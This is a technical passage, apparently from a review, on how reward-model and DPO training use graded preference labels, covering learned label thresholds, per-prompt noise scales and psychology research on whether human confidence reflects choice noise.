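Label cleaning mattered about as much as the choice of loss. When Wang and colleagues kept the 10% of pairs that they normally discard for disagreement, their weighted model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. Their main comparison therefore used data with much of the visible disagreement already removed, and the losses might rank differently on noisier labels.

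They did not test soft labels. Apple reports that soft labels worked better than margins, but gives no figures. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) combined the two, using preference strengths that the researchers calculated rather than collected from annotators. On the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, training loss fell quickly while validation loss rose, a sign of overfitting. Soft labels slowed the fall in training loss, and the combination worked particularly well on these pairs. These results fit the idea that a finite target stops the model from becoming too sure of an easy pair.

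Afsharrad and colleagues provide the broadest comparison. They trained three base models on each of HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested them on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, for 12 comparisons. Among margins, weights and soft labels, weights scored highest in five, margins in four and soft labels in three. Soft labels beat margins in only four of the 12, which doesn't support Apple's finding as a general rule.

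The results also depended heavily on the training data. With a Llama base model, soft labels scored 8.0 points below margins on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, but 3.4 points above them after training on HelpSteer3. If one of these losses described annotators' noise much better than the others, we would expect a more consistent advantage. However, a loss could have the right general form but badly chosen numbers attached to the labels, and benchmark accuracy is a poor test of either the form or the numbers.

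### Current practice

The plain Bradley–Terry loss remains the usual choice for training reward models. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes training with a Bradley–Terry loss as typical, and Lambert presents the version without a margin as standard. Research on strength labels still commonly uses margins, weights and soft labels. Afsharrad and colleagues used them as baselines in 2026, and Khorasani and colleagues used margins that year.

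Apple may be an exception among large developers. Its 2025 report describes a preference loss combined with ratings of single responses, "similar to our previous model version". The report does not give the formula, so we can't be sure that Apple still uses soft labels.

The same report also describes dealing with noise by choosing better prompts. Apple's graders tended to disagree about which response was better when they found it hard to judge how helpful the responses were. Apple trained a separate reward model to predict how well preferences and helpfulness judgements would fit together, and used the prompts with the best predicted fit in reinforcement learning. These prompts improved the Arena Hard result by 4% over an earlier set. This method avoids some of the noisy cases without estimating β.

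Preference-based reward models are also now only one source of reward. Apple uses them for general helpfulness but checks mathematical answers with rules. Lambert describes a similar division in DeepSeek R1, where reinforcement learning on reasoning problems comes first and preference reward models then help refine the result. Lambert also notes that the developers of the most advanced models have not released full details of their training, so it is harder to establish how they use strength labels.

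## Can thresholds and noise be learned from the labels?

Margins, weights and soft labels depend on numbers that developers choose by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the thresholds between labels from the data, together with the rewards. They use the ordered-response model with β set to 1.

### From one reward gap to seven labels

HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 score each pair from −3 to 3, so the model needs six thresholds to separate seven labels. In the symmetric version, the thresholds for preferring the second response mirror those for preferring the first.

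Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 in each direction, and the first response is better by 1. The chance that an annotator's perceived gap exceeds a threshold t is σ(1 − t). Subtracting the chances for neighbouring thresholds gives the probability of each label.

| Label for the first response | Perceived gap | Chance of exceeding the lower threshold | Probability of this label |
|---|---|---|---|
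| 3, "much better" | Above 3 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 2, "better" | 1.5 to 3 | 37.8% | 25.8% |
| 1, "slightly better" | 0.5 to 1.5 | 62.2% | 24.5% |
| 0, about equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 81.8% | 19.5% |
| −1, slightly worse | −1.5 to −0.5 | 92.4% | 10.7% |
| −2, worse | −3 to −1.5 | 98.2% | 5.8% |
| −3, much worse | Below −3 | 100% | 1.8% |

The probabilities add up to 1, unlike those in the margin loss. Training adjusts both the rewards and the thresholds to minimise the negative log probability of the label the annotator gave. If annotators say "much better" more often than the model predicts, for example, training can lower the threshold for that label.

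For the strongest label, this loss is the same as Llama 2's margin loss, except that the model learns the margin. At a gap of 1, a "much better" label widens the gap with a push of 0.88, just as a fixed margin of 3 would. A "better" label widens it with a push of 0.50. A "slightly better" label gives no push, because 1 is midway between that label's thresholds, and a label of 0 gives a push of −0.44, which narrows the gap.

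The gap of 1 lies in the range for "slightly better", but "better" is the more likely label because its range is wider. In this example, choosing the range that contains the gap therefore predicts a different grade from choosing the most likely label, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe the two methods as equivalent.

The researchers also tried an asymmetric version, which learns all six thresholds separately. They suggest that annotators may be more cautious about strongly endorsing a response than about strongly criticising it. But in a comparison, calling the first response much better is the same as calling the second much worse. Any asymmetry would have to come from the order in which annotators saw the responses, so mirrored thresholds seem a sensible default.

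Neither version learns the noise. Both fix β at 1, so the fitted thresholds estimate βt, the threshold t measured in units of noise. Both versions also use one set of thresholds for every annotator and every prompt.

### Why the scale can grow without limit

The thresholds can be hard to estimate even in units of noise. Afsharrad and colleagues show in Theorem 3.1 that if a model places every training pair in the range for its label, multiplying all of its rewards and thresholds by the same number greater than 1 always lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero as the multiplier grows, so there is no finite best fit.

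Suppose annotators labelled two pairs "slightly better", and the thresholds for that label are reward gaps of 0.5 and 1.5. The model gives one pair a gap of 1, which is in range, and the other a gap of 2, which is too large.

| Rewards and thresholds multiplied by | Probability of "slightly better", original gap 1 | Probability of "slightly better", original gap 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5% | 19.5% |
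| 2 | 46.2% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 98.7% | 0.7% |

Multiplying everything by 10 while β stays at 1 amounts to assuming a tenth as much noise. This improves the fit for a pair whose gap is in the right range and eventually worsens it for a pair whose gap isn't. The best multiplier is about 2.6 if half of the pairs resemble the one with a gap of 2, and about 5.9 if only a tenth do. So the pairs that the model can't fit keep the scale finite, and they are its only evidence of noise.

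A large network can remove that evidence by memorising the labels. On HelpSteer3, one symmetric model eventually predicted about 85% of its training labels exactly. That falls short of the theorem's condition, but without a penalty the thresholds still grew throughout training. Kaufmann and colleagues point out the same danger for plain choices when each pair has only one label. The model would then imply that annotators almost never make mistakes, but only because no pair was labelled twice.

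Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty to the loss, a constant λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. The penalty also limits the rewards, because the gaps between rewards have to fit between the thresholds. With λ at 0.1 or 1, both the thresholds and the rewards settled at finite values.

The penalty therefore helps to set the scale. Suppose every pair looked like the one with a gap of 1, and we added the penalty to the average loss per pair. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 would then shrink the best multiplier to about a third of its previous value, even with the same labels. Squaring also penalises the outer thresholds most, so the penalty can distort the ratios between thresholds, which the labels could otherwise determine. The researchers tried values of λ from 0 to 10 and found that the best value, usually between 0.1 and 5, varied with the base model and dataset. A difference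 between the thresholds of two such models therefore doesn't show that one group of annotators was noisier.

In Bayesian terms, a penalty on squared thresholds is a prior belief that the thresholds are close to zero. Grillo and Zappalà (2026) state their prior explicitly in *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation*. In their method, a person ranks a few options and puts blank cards between neighbours, with more cards for a larger difference. The method then learns both the values and how that person turns differences in value into numbers of cards. In simulations covering 768 configurations, the cards made the results significantly more accurate than the ranking alone, and the method still performed well when answers were inconsistent. Its value function is a sum of simple curves, one for each criterion, so it is much less able to memorise answers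 than a language model, but the prior still matters when there are few answers.

The penalty also makes one of Afsharrad and colleagues' results harder to interpret. They compared the symmetric model with a plain Bradley–Terry model on the RewardBench pairs that each model ranked wrongly. The symmetric model made 282 errors with an average gap of 0.50, and the plain model made 433 with an average gap of 3.83. The researchers interpret the smaller gap as much better calibration.

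The drop in the number of errors doesn't depend on the unit of reward, but the drop in their size does. The average error shrank by a factor of 7.6, and the largest by a factor of about 8, from 20 to 2.5. Dividing the plain model's rewards by 8 would shrink its errors by about as much without making it any better calibrated. A fairer test would compare each model's reward gaps on pairs it ranks wrongly with its gaps on pairs it ranks correctly.

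### Uneven benchmark results

Afsharrad and colleagues included their own models in their comparison of margins, weights and soft labels. The table shows the accuracy of the symmetric model and of the best of these three hand-set methods.

| Training data and base model | RM-Bench, symmetric | RM-Bench, best hand-set | RewardBench, symmetric | RewardBench, best hand-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 65.1 | 65.7 (margin) | 84.3 | 80.2 (margin) |
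| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 64.7 | 63.0 (weight) | 77.9 | 80.0 (weight) |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 63.7 | 62.7 (soft label) | 76.8 | 80.7 (soft label) |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 67.6 | 67.3 (weight) | 80.7 | 80.5 (soft label) |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 60.1 | 62.0 (margin) | 74.9 | 75.6 (weight) |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 61.5 | 60.9 (margin) | 76.4 | 73.0 (weight) |

The symmetric model beats the best of the three other methods in seven of the 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 4.1 points, and loses in the other five, by 0.6 to 3.9. This is a strict test, since a developer wouldn't know in advance which of the three to use. The symmetric model does better against any single method, leading margins by 2.0 points, weights by 1.8 and soft labels by 4.3 on average across the 12 comparisons.

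But learning the thresholds can't be the whole explanation, because the asymmetric model also learns them and its average is 67.6%, below the 69.1% for margins and 69.4% for weights. The researchers take the symmetric model's advantage as evidence that people use the labels symmetrically. They may be right, but the asymmetric model has only three more parameters, in a network with at least seven billion, and it is hard to see how these could cause enough overfitting to put it 3.5 points behind the symmetric model. Unstable training seems more likely. With weak penalties, the thresholds sometimes jumped suddenly, and the researchers excluded versions of the model saved during those jumps.

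All of these results come from a single random seed, so they don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs of the same model.

### Predicting the exact label

Afsharrad and colleagues measured benchmark accuracy and also tested whether their symmetric model could predict the label itself. The paper reports two rather different sets of results from different data.

| Data | Exact label | Within one level |
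|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, validation pairs | About 55% | About 85% |
| HelpSteer2, 448 test pairs | 29.7% | 72.5% |

The paper's introduction quotes the 85%. HelpSteer3 has more than four times as many training pairs as HelpSteer2, which may explain some of the difference. The mix of labels also differs. Zeros make up about 22% of the training pairs in HelpSteer2 and 6% in HelpSteer3.

If the HelpSteer2 test pairs resemble the training pairs, always guessing 0 would be right about 22% of the time, so the model's 29.7% is only a modest improvement. It predicted 60.2% of its training labels exactly, which suggests that much of what it learned about exact grades did not carry over to new pairs.

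The researchers then asked whether thresholds have to be learned together with the rewards. They trained reward models with margins, weights and soft labels, froze them, and fitted thresholds to the models' reward gaps.

| Method on the HelpSteer2 test pairs | Exact label | Within one level | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds learned with the rewards | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |
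| Margins, thresholds fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Soft labels, thresholds fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Weights, thresholds fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |

Joint training clearly did better than fitting thresholds afterwards, and Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the later fits can't recover the same information. But all three later fits did worse than always guessing 0 probably would, so comparing joint training with them is less informative than the large differences make it seem.

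There are two likely reasons they did so badly. First, the researchers fitted the thresholds to pairs the reward models had trained on five times, and a model's reward gaps may be much larger on memorised pairs than on new ones. Fitting the thresholds to held-out pairs would avoid this. Second, the later fit kept β at 1. Margins stretch a model's reward gaps and soft labels compress them, so each model probably needed a different β to turn its gaps into label probabilities. Fitting β as well would take little extra work and would show how much of the advantage comes from learning everything together.

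### Moving every label by one level

Afsharrad and colleagues also deliberately added noise to the training labels. In one test they moved labels up or down one level at random, though a label already at either end of the scale could stay there. In another they replaced labels with any of the seven levels at random. The table shows average accuracy for the symmetric Llama model trained on HelpSteer2.

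| Share of labels changed | RewardBench, moved one level | RewardBench, replaced at random | RM-Bench, moved one level | RM-Bench, replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 84.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 | 66.9 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 | 65.5 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 | 64.7 | 45.2 |

Moving every label by one level, up or down at random, made almost no difference to accuracy. The researchers call this a systematic shift and suggest that the learned thresholds absorb it. Thresholds could absorb a shift in a consistent direction, as when an annotator always exaggerates, but no set of thresholds can undo random shifts.

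A simpler explanation is that the moved labels keep most of the useful information. A "slightly better" can become "better" or 0, but it can't become a preference for the other response. The average strength also stays about the same. If many similar pairs should be labeled "better", about half will now be labeled "much better" and half "slightly better", and a model trained on all of them can still learn the middle strength. Random replacement is more harmful because it reverses a preference three times in seven.

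So training doesn't seem to need an accurate grade on every pair, but this doesn't show that grades are useless. To test that, we would have to keep the direction of each preference, shuffle the strengths among the pairs, and see whether accuracy stayed the same.

Moving the labels at random makes annotators look less consistent, so it should change a sound estimate of βt. Yet accuracy hardly changes, so good accuracy doesn't show that the thresholds or the noise level are right.

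The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 72.6% as the share of moved labels rose to 75%, then jumped to 88.1% when the researchers moved all of them. Moving more labels is unlikely to have made the model 15 points better at judging reasoning. If chance can change one category's score that much, it could also explain many of the symmetric model's leads and losses.

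### A noise scale for each prompt

The ordinal model assumes the same noise everywhere. Khorasani and colleagues try to learn how their noise scale, q = 1/β, differs between prompts.

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which they use, a response has a high implicit reward if the trained model makes it much more probable than the original model did. The method fits the scale before it trains the final model:

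1. Divide the prompts into five groups, keeping all comparisons for a prompt together.
2. Train five pilot models, each on four of the groups, with margins of 1, 2 and 3 and the same noise scale for every prompt.
3. Use each pilot to calculate reward gaps for the group it did not train on, so that no pilot scores a prompt it has memorised.
4. Subtract each label's margin from the pilot's gap, and train a small network to choose a q for each prompt that makes these differences fit the loss well.
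5. Freeze that network and train the final model on scores of (gap − margin)/q.

The small network takes as input a compressed description of the prompt and, in some versions, its subject area, but not the responses or the labels. The researchers keep q between 0.5 and 2 and fix its geometric mean over the training prompts at 1, so the network can learn only which prompts are noisier than others. People who use the finished model don't need the pilots or the scale network.

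These restrictions are necessary because a larger q lowers the loss when the pilot's gap is smaller than the margin, and a smaller q lowers it when the gap is larger.

| Pilot's gap minus the margin | Loss if q = 0.5 | Loss if q = 1 | Loss if q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4.02 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

In an earlier experiment, Khorasani and colleagues learned the scale and the final model together, without fixing the scale's average. Most gaps fell short of their margins, so q rose close to its maximum of 2 for nearly every prompt, averaging 1.99. This is the reverse of Theorem 3.1, where a model that fits everything behaves as if there were no noise. In both cases, researchers have to set a limit to stop the scale from drifting.

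### What the learned scale adds

The best-performing version also divides each response's implicit reward by its length in tokens. Without this step, long responses can produce large gaps because they contain more tokens. Khorasani and colleagues prove that differences in length can make the fitted q vary between prompts even if the margins and the gaps per token are identical.

To separate the effect of the learned scale from that of length normalisation, they trained a control with the same margins and normalisation but with q fixed at 1. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The HelpSteer3 columns show how often a separate reward model preferred each method's answers to those of ordinary DPO, with each tie counting as half a win. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4.1 to compare each model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's, and adjusts for length.

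| Method | HelpSteer3, 400 prompts | HelpSteer3, 800 prompts | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 50.0% | 16.4% |
| Margins only | 58.1% | 54.8% | 15.7% |
| Margins and learned scale | 59.4% | 55.8% | 17.0% |
| Margins and length normalisation | 62.0% | 56.6% | 17.8% |
| Margins, length normalisation and learned scale | 68.0% | 65.3% | 21.6% |

With length normalisation, the learned scale adds 6.0 points on the 400 prompts and 8.8 on the 800. Compared directly with the control on the 800 prompts, the model with the learned scale won 57.7% of the time (95% interval 54.3% to 61.0%). This is fairly good evidence that the scale helped, especially as the researchers chose the method on the 400 prompts before confirming it on the other 800.

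Without length normalisation, the learned scale adds only about one point, but that 8B model's scale came from pilots of a 1B model, which may have limited the benefit. On the 1B model, adding a learned scale to the margins raised the win rate from 50.5% to 58.8% on the 400 prompts and from 50.6% to 55.9% on the 800.

The main results use one training seed, and the intervals account only for variation from the choice of test prompts. The method also requires much more training. The five 8B pilots took 1,133 training updates in total, compared with 150 for the final model.

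### Does the scale measure annotators' noise?

Khorasani and colleagues warn that it need not, since the fitted q may also reflect difficult tasks, unclear prompts or errors in the pilots.

Because of how they fit q, variation in q is not enough to show that the noise varies. Suppose a pilot assigns a gap of 1 to a pair that annotators called "much better". The gap is 2 short of the margin, which favours a high q. If annotators had called the pair "slightly better", the gap would have matched the margin and would not have favoured a high q. A prompt can therefore look noisy because annotators had a strong preference that the pilot underestimated, even though the researchers' check found more agreement where labels were stronger. They also show that two prompts can get different scales when their gaps exceed their margins by the same amount.

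The scale q could improve the final model even if it doesn't measure noise, because it also changes how much each prompt affects training. When the gap equals the margin, the loss gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude 1/(2q), so the gradient for a prompt with q = 0.5 is four times as large as for one with q = 2.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) describes the same double role for DPO's β, which acts as both an inverse noise level and a multiplier on the training step. In experiments on HelpSteer3, the initial push on the model was proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range, and very small values of β left the model almost unchanged. Kruzhilov proposes a loss that has the same best solution but lets developers set the noise level and step size separately.

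Optimisers that adapt their step size can partly hide this effect when β is the same for all the data. They can't remove it when q differs between prompts in the same batch, because they adjust the combined step, not each prompt's share. Multiplying each prompt's loss by its q would equalise the push at the margin. Khorasani and colleagues mention Ada-DPO, an earlier method that does this with a scale for each comparison, but they don't use it as a control for their own method.

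They did try training a scale to predict annotators' disagreement directly, using a network that predicted from the prompt how widely the annotators' labels for each pair were spread. On held-out prompts, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual spread, so it had learned almost nothing about disagreement. Yet the 1B model trained with the resulting scale beat ordinary DPO 56.0% of the time on the 400 prompts, compared with 50.5% for margins alone. On the 800 prompts it won 54.4% of the time, and 55.1% with a second training seed.

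Some of that advantage may be luck, but it suggests that a scale can be useful even if it contains almost no information about noise. A simple further test would be to shuffle the fitted values of q among the prompts. If the shuffled scale worked just as well, the benefit would have to come from varying how strongly training pushes on each prompt rather than from knowing which prompts were noisy.

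## Do people know how noisy their own choices are?

Khorasani and colleagues tried to predict annotators' disagreement from the prompt alone, and their network learned almost nothing. We could instead ask people how sure they are. Psychologists and economists have done this for years, mostly with choices about snacks and money.

A strength or confidence report can help us find β only if people notice when their own judgement is noisy and the report reflects that noise separately from the reward gap. People seem to have some insight into how consistent their choices are, but it is much less clear whether their confidence reflects noise separately from the gap.

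### Confidence and changes of mind

In an early experiment by De Martino and colleagues (2013), people chose between pairs of foods and rated their confidence in each choice. In a bidding task, they also stated how much they would pay for each food, which gave a separate measure of its value. Confidence rose with the difference in value between the two foods, and confident choices followed the stated values more closely than unconfident ones did, according to *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* (Plate, Govil and colleagues, 2025).

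Folke, Jacobsen and colleagues (2017), in *Explicit representation of confidence informs future value-based decisions*, showed people the same choices again. The 28 participants priced 16 common snacks and then chose between every possible pair twice, which took 240 choices each. When they had reported low confidence, they were more likely to switch to the other snack the second time. The effect was strongest in people whose confidence reports were most accurate. Confident choices also broke transitivity less often. (Someone breaks it by choosing crisps over nuts, nuts over chocolate, and chocolate over crisps.)

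*Intertemporal choice reflects value comparison rather than self-control* (2022) reports a similar pattern in choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. People were more confident in decisions that matched their separate valuations of the rewards, and more likely to change their minds about decisions they had been unsure of.

All of this could happen even if β never changed, because a small reward gap makes people less confident and also more likely to switch and to contradict themselves. To learn whether people notice their own noise, we have to compare choices with the same reward gap.

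*Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making* comes closer to this. In its task, 34 people made two decisions in a row about stimuli whose difference the researchers controlled. The researchers split the first decisions into high and low confidence separately at each level of difference. People changed their minds in 12.0% of high-confidence trials and 20.5% of low-confidence ones, although the stimuli were equally far apart in both groups.

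### Confident choices look less noisy even when they aren't

Even that comparison doesn't show that people know their β, because they rate their confidence after forming an impression, and the impression already contains the error.

For the careless version of Maya, β is 1 and the true gap between lentil and tomato soup is 1. Both stay the same every day, but the gap she perceives varies because she makes an independent error each day. If she calls herself confident whenever the perceived gap is larger than 1.5 in either direction, she is confident on 45% of days.

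| | Confident on the first day | Not confident on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Chose lentil on the first day | 83% | 65% |
| Switches soups on the second day | 35% | 43% |
| Second and third choices differ from each other | 39% | 39% |

If we fitted β separately to the first-day choices in each column, we would get 1.6 for the confident days and 0.6 for the others. Both estimates are wrong, because sorting by confidence puts more of the lucky impressions in the confident column and more of the unlucky ones in the other. Sorting also makes her switching rate differ between the columns, because an unconfident first choice is more likely to have been a slip.

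The last row avoids the problem by comparing two later choices with each other and ignoring the first choice. If confidence reflected a lasting difference in βΔ between pairs, the later choices would disagree less often for the pairs she had been confident about. This test requires at least three presentations of each pair, whether of snacks or chatbot answers, and the snack experiment had only two.

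Maya's confidence still helps us spot which answers were probably slips, so a learner could sensibly give her unconfident answers less weight. But we can't conclude from it that she judges carefully on some days and carelessly on others.

### Confidence as a gap divided by noise

Plate and colleagues treat confidence as a person's estimate of how likely they would be to make the same choice again. This definition suits preferences, which have no right answer to check against. In their model, a person divides the perceived distance between the options by an estimate of how noisy that perception is, and the result determines their confidence rating.

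People's estimates of their own noise are uncertain. Suppose Maya perceives a gap of 2 and her noise is really 1. Dividing the gap by her estimate of the noise gives 2 if the estimate is correct, 1 if she thinks the noise is 2, and 4 if she thinks it is 0.5. Plate and colleagues use the term "meta-uncertainty" for how much this estimate varies. People with low meta-uncertainty know their own noise well, so their ratings closely follow the reliability of their choices.

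Researchers recruited 128 people online for three tasks. In one, people chose between smaller immediate payments and larger delayed ones. In another, they chose between a certain payment and a lottery, and the researchers sometimes hid part of the information about the lottery's odds. After each choice in these two tasks, participants rated from 1 to 4 how confident they were that the choice reflected their true preference. The third task asked which way a striped pattern was tilted.

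Meta-uncertainty was correlated across the two preference tasks (0.58, 95% interval 0.29 to 0.80), so people who know their own noise well when choosing between payment dates tend to know it well when choosing between lotteries. The sensitivity of people's choices to differences in value, which is in effect their β, explained almost none of the variation in meta-uncertainty, so people who choose noisily can still know how noisy their choices are.

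The evidence that this skill is general is weaker. Of four comparisons between a preference task and a version of the tilt task, only one gave substantial evidence of a correlation. The two preference tasks shared a rating scale that the tilt task didn't use, so some of the 0.58 might come from people's habits with that scale. The model is meant to correct for such habits by estimating where each person moves from one rating to the next. Plate and colleagues also excluded people whose confidence ratings barely varied, but an annotation project that hires such people still has to handle their answers.

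In this model, doubling the perceived gap raises confidence exactly as much as halving the estimated noise. If people produce confidence this way, even someone with perfect self-knowledge reports only a function of βΔ, a product we could already learn from enough choices.

### Asking about one option at a time

Asking about a single option can keep the gap out of the answer. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) did this in experiments with more than 3,000 participants. In the main lottery experiment, 500 people stated the certain payment they would value as much as a lottery. Each lottery paid a prize of $15 to $25 with some probability and otherwise nothing. They then said how certain they were, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5, that the lottery's true value to them was within 50 cents of that amount.

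This question has no second lottery, so a large gap between options can't make people feel sure. The 50 cents also lets us measure noise in dollars, which neither labelled steps nor an ordinary confidence scale does. If a person's uncertainty follows a bell curve, being 50% certain implies a standard deviation of about 74 cents, and being 90% certain implies about 30 cents.

People were less than fully certain in more than 80% of the lottery decisions. Their uncertainty was fairly stable across repeated decisions of the same kind, with a correlation of about 0.7. Enke and Graeber also report that this uncertainty correlated strongly with how much people's answers varied when they faced the same problem again, as it should if it measures noise.

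People reported more uncertainty when some problems were made harder, for instance by writing the probabilities as algebraic expressions. This change leaves the lottery's payoffs and odds the same, so its value should stay the same too. The increase is therefore good evidence that reports of uncertainty respond to difficulty itself.

*Confidence in Evaluations and Value-Based Decisions Reflects Variation in Experienced Values* provides more evidence of this kind. In two preregistered experiments, varying the spread of the values people had experienced with an object affected their confidence. A third found a related pattern for ordinary foods. If Maya has had some excellent lentil soups at the canteen and some dreadful ones, she should feel less sure how good lentil is than if they had all been decent. Her choices will be noisy if she goes by whichever soup she happens to remember, but may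 not be if she goes by the average.

People can be uncertain without being noisy, like the annotator who is only 60% sure but always picks the same answer. Someone who has no idea what a lottery is worth might say half the prize every time. The strong correlation between uncertainty and variability suggests that most participants weren't like this.

Enke and Graeber's main result also raises a problem for strength reports. More uncertain people's answers varied less with the odds, as if they had started from a middling value and adjusted too little. In the researchers' model, the average answer is a weighted mix of the person's true valuation and a default, and noisier people give the true valuation less weight.

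Suppose two people would both value lotteries at their average payout if they could work it out, and both default to $10 when the prize is $20. One gives the true value a weight of 0.75, and the other gives it 0.25.

| Lottery | True value | Average answer, weight 0.75 | Average answer, weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of $20 | $18 | $16 | $12 |
| 10% chance of $20 | $2 | $4 | $8 |
| Difference | $16 | $12 | $4 |

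The true gap is $16 for both people, but the noisier person reports a gap a third as large as the other's. If strength reports shrink in the same way, dividing the log-odds of a person's choices by their reported gaps would overestimate β, especially for the noisiest people. The estimate would be 1.33 times the true β for the less noisy person and 4 times for the noisier one. If the less noisy person's true β were three times the noisier person's, both would get the same estimate.

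### Letting certainty set the noise level

Economists have a direct way to put certainty ratings into a choice model. In a survey choice experiment, people choose between options described by their features and prices, such as two plans for cleaning up a river. After each choice, they rate how certain they are, say from 1 to 5. Writing c for that rating, a simple version of the model is

P(first plan) = σ(β(c) × Δ), where β(c) = e^(γc).

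The exponential keeps β positive, and γ sets how quickly noise changes with certainty. If γ is 0, certainty does not affect noise, but if γ is positive, people's choices depend more strongly on the gap when they are more certain. The gap Δ is a weighted sum of the differences in features, as it was for the drink-serving robot.

An algorithm estimates the weights and γ together by finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose that making one plan £20 more expensive lowers the log-odds of choosing it by 2 when people rate their certainty 5, but by only 0.5 when they rate it 1. The estimate of β would then be four times as high at a rating of 5 as at a rating of 1. Since the ratings are four steps apart, γ is ln(4)/4, or about 0.35.

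The formula has no constant for the overall level of β because, as with plain choices, the weights would absorb it. The model therefore gives only relative noise levels.

The model also assumes that people want the same things whether or not they are certain, which we can partly check. If uncertainty only adds noise, the effects of price, fish stocks and water clarity should all be a quarter as large at the bottom of the scale. If price loses most of its effect and water clarity loses none, the uncertain respondents probably have different priorities.

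A language annotation project tested whether certainty predicts reliability across several questions. In *Decomposing Generalization*, Govindarajan, Van Durme and White (2019) asked people yes-or-no questions about highlighted words, such as whether the words referred to a particular thing or to a kind of thing. Ten annotators judged each item and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers modelled how agreement between two annotators depended on the product of their confidence ratings.

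The table gives the estimated agreement as κ, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The low-confidence column applies when at least one annotator has the lowest possible confidence, and the high-confidence column applies when both have the highest.

| Question about the highlighted words | κ, low confidence | κ, high confidence |
|---|---|---|
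| Noun phrase: a particular thing? | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Noun phrase: a kind of thing? | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Noun phrase: something abstract? | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Predicate: a particular situation? | −0.11 | 0.54 |
| Predicate: something dynamic? | −0.02 | 0.22 |
| Predicate: something hypothetical? | −0.04 | 0.60 |

Agreement rose with confidence on every question, but by very different amounts. Even fully confident annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance about whether a predicate was dynamic. They may have been using different definitions, a disagreement they could not have detected by examining their own judgments. A γ fitted to one kind of question would therefore fit another poorly.

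Some annotators chose "totally confident" every time, so Govindarajan and colleagues replaced each rating with its position among that person's own ratings. Someone who always gives the same rating then gets a middling score for everything. This is reasonable for finding a person's least certain answers, but it also removes any real difference in average certainty between people, so we couldn't use the rescaled ratings to judge whether Anna is generally less noisy than Ben.

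### Counting the gap twice

The main objection to using confidence as a measure of noise is that confidence also rises with the gap in reward between the options. Suppose Maya's β is always 1, and she judges two pairs of soups with gaps of 1 and 2. She chooses the better soup 73% of the time in the first pair and 88% in the second, and her reported confidence matches those rates. An analyst who attributes all of her extra confidence to lower noise might set β to 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second.

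The analyst then predicts βΔ = 2 × 2 = 4 for the second pair, or 98%, when the right answer is 88%. This counts the larger gap twice, once as Δ and again through β. If the analyst doesn't know the gaps and infers them from Maya's choices, the analyst instead underestimates the second gap. Her log-odds of 2, divided by a β of 2, give a gap of 1, so the two pairs appear to have equal gaps even though her preference is stronger in the second.

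Fitting the scale function to data doesn't automatically cause this error. If the survey's features gave the true gaps exactly, and certainty depended only on those gaps, the best estimate of γ would be 0, because certainty would add no information about the choices beyond what the gaps already provide.

But surveys never measure gaps that well. Suppose Maya's stated prices put one snack £1 ahead of another in each of two pairs, but her real gaps are £2 in the first pair and zero in the second. With a β of 1 per pound, she chooses the higher-priced snack 88% of the time in the first pair and 50% in the second, and feels much surer about the first. Since both gaps look like £1, we would conclude that her β is 2 when she is confident and 0 when she isn't, even though it is 1 in both cases. This could explain some of why confident choices matched stated prices more closely in the food experiments.

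Folke and colleagues used a related measure, judging how accurate someone's confidence was by how much more steeply their confident choices followed the prices than their unconfident ones did. Plate and colleagues object that this difference also depends on how sharply the person chooses in general and on how readily they report high confidence.

Confidence also depends on things other than gap and noise. According to *Neural and computational underpinnings of biased confidence in human reinforcement learning*, the difference in value between the options and the value of the chosen option together best explained people's confidence in a learning task. People would then be more confident choosing between two excellent options than between two mediocre ones with the same gap. *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* describes a similar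 bias, in which the prospect of a gain raised confidence and the prospect of a loss lowered it, even when difficulty and performance were similar. If annotators behave this way, a scale function would underestimate the noise in comparisons between good chatbot answers.

### Ways to take the gap out

The simplest reply is to control for the gap by predicting each certainty rating from the estimated gap and letting only the unexplained part affect β. This removes the part of the double count that the estimated gap captures. But in the snack example both estimated gaps were £1, so all of Maya's extra confidence would count as unexplained and we would still get the wrong answer. The correction therefore depends on how accurately we measure the gap. A reward model's own scores are a risky measure, because we would use them to estimate the noise but need to know the noise to interpret them.

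Giving each item its own baseline can help even when we can't measure the gap. Govindarajan and colleagues did this in their model of agreement, so items that everyone tends to agree on don't account for the whole effect of confidence. The model then mostly compares people judging the same item. Those who happened to get a clear impression will still be more confident and more likely to side with the majority, as Maya was on her confident days.

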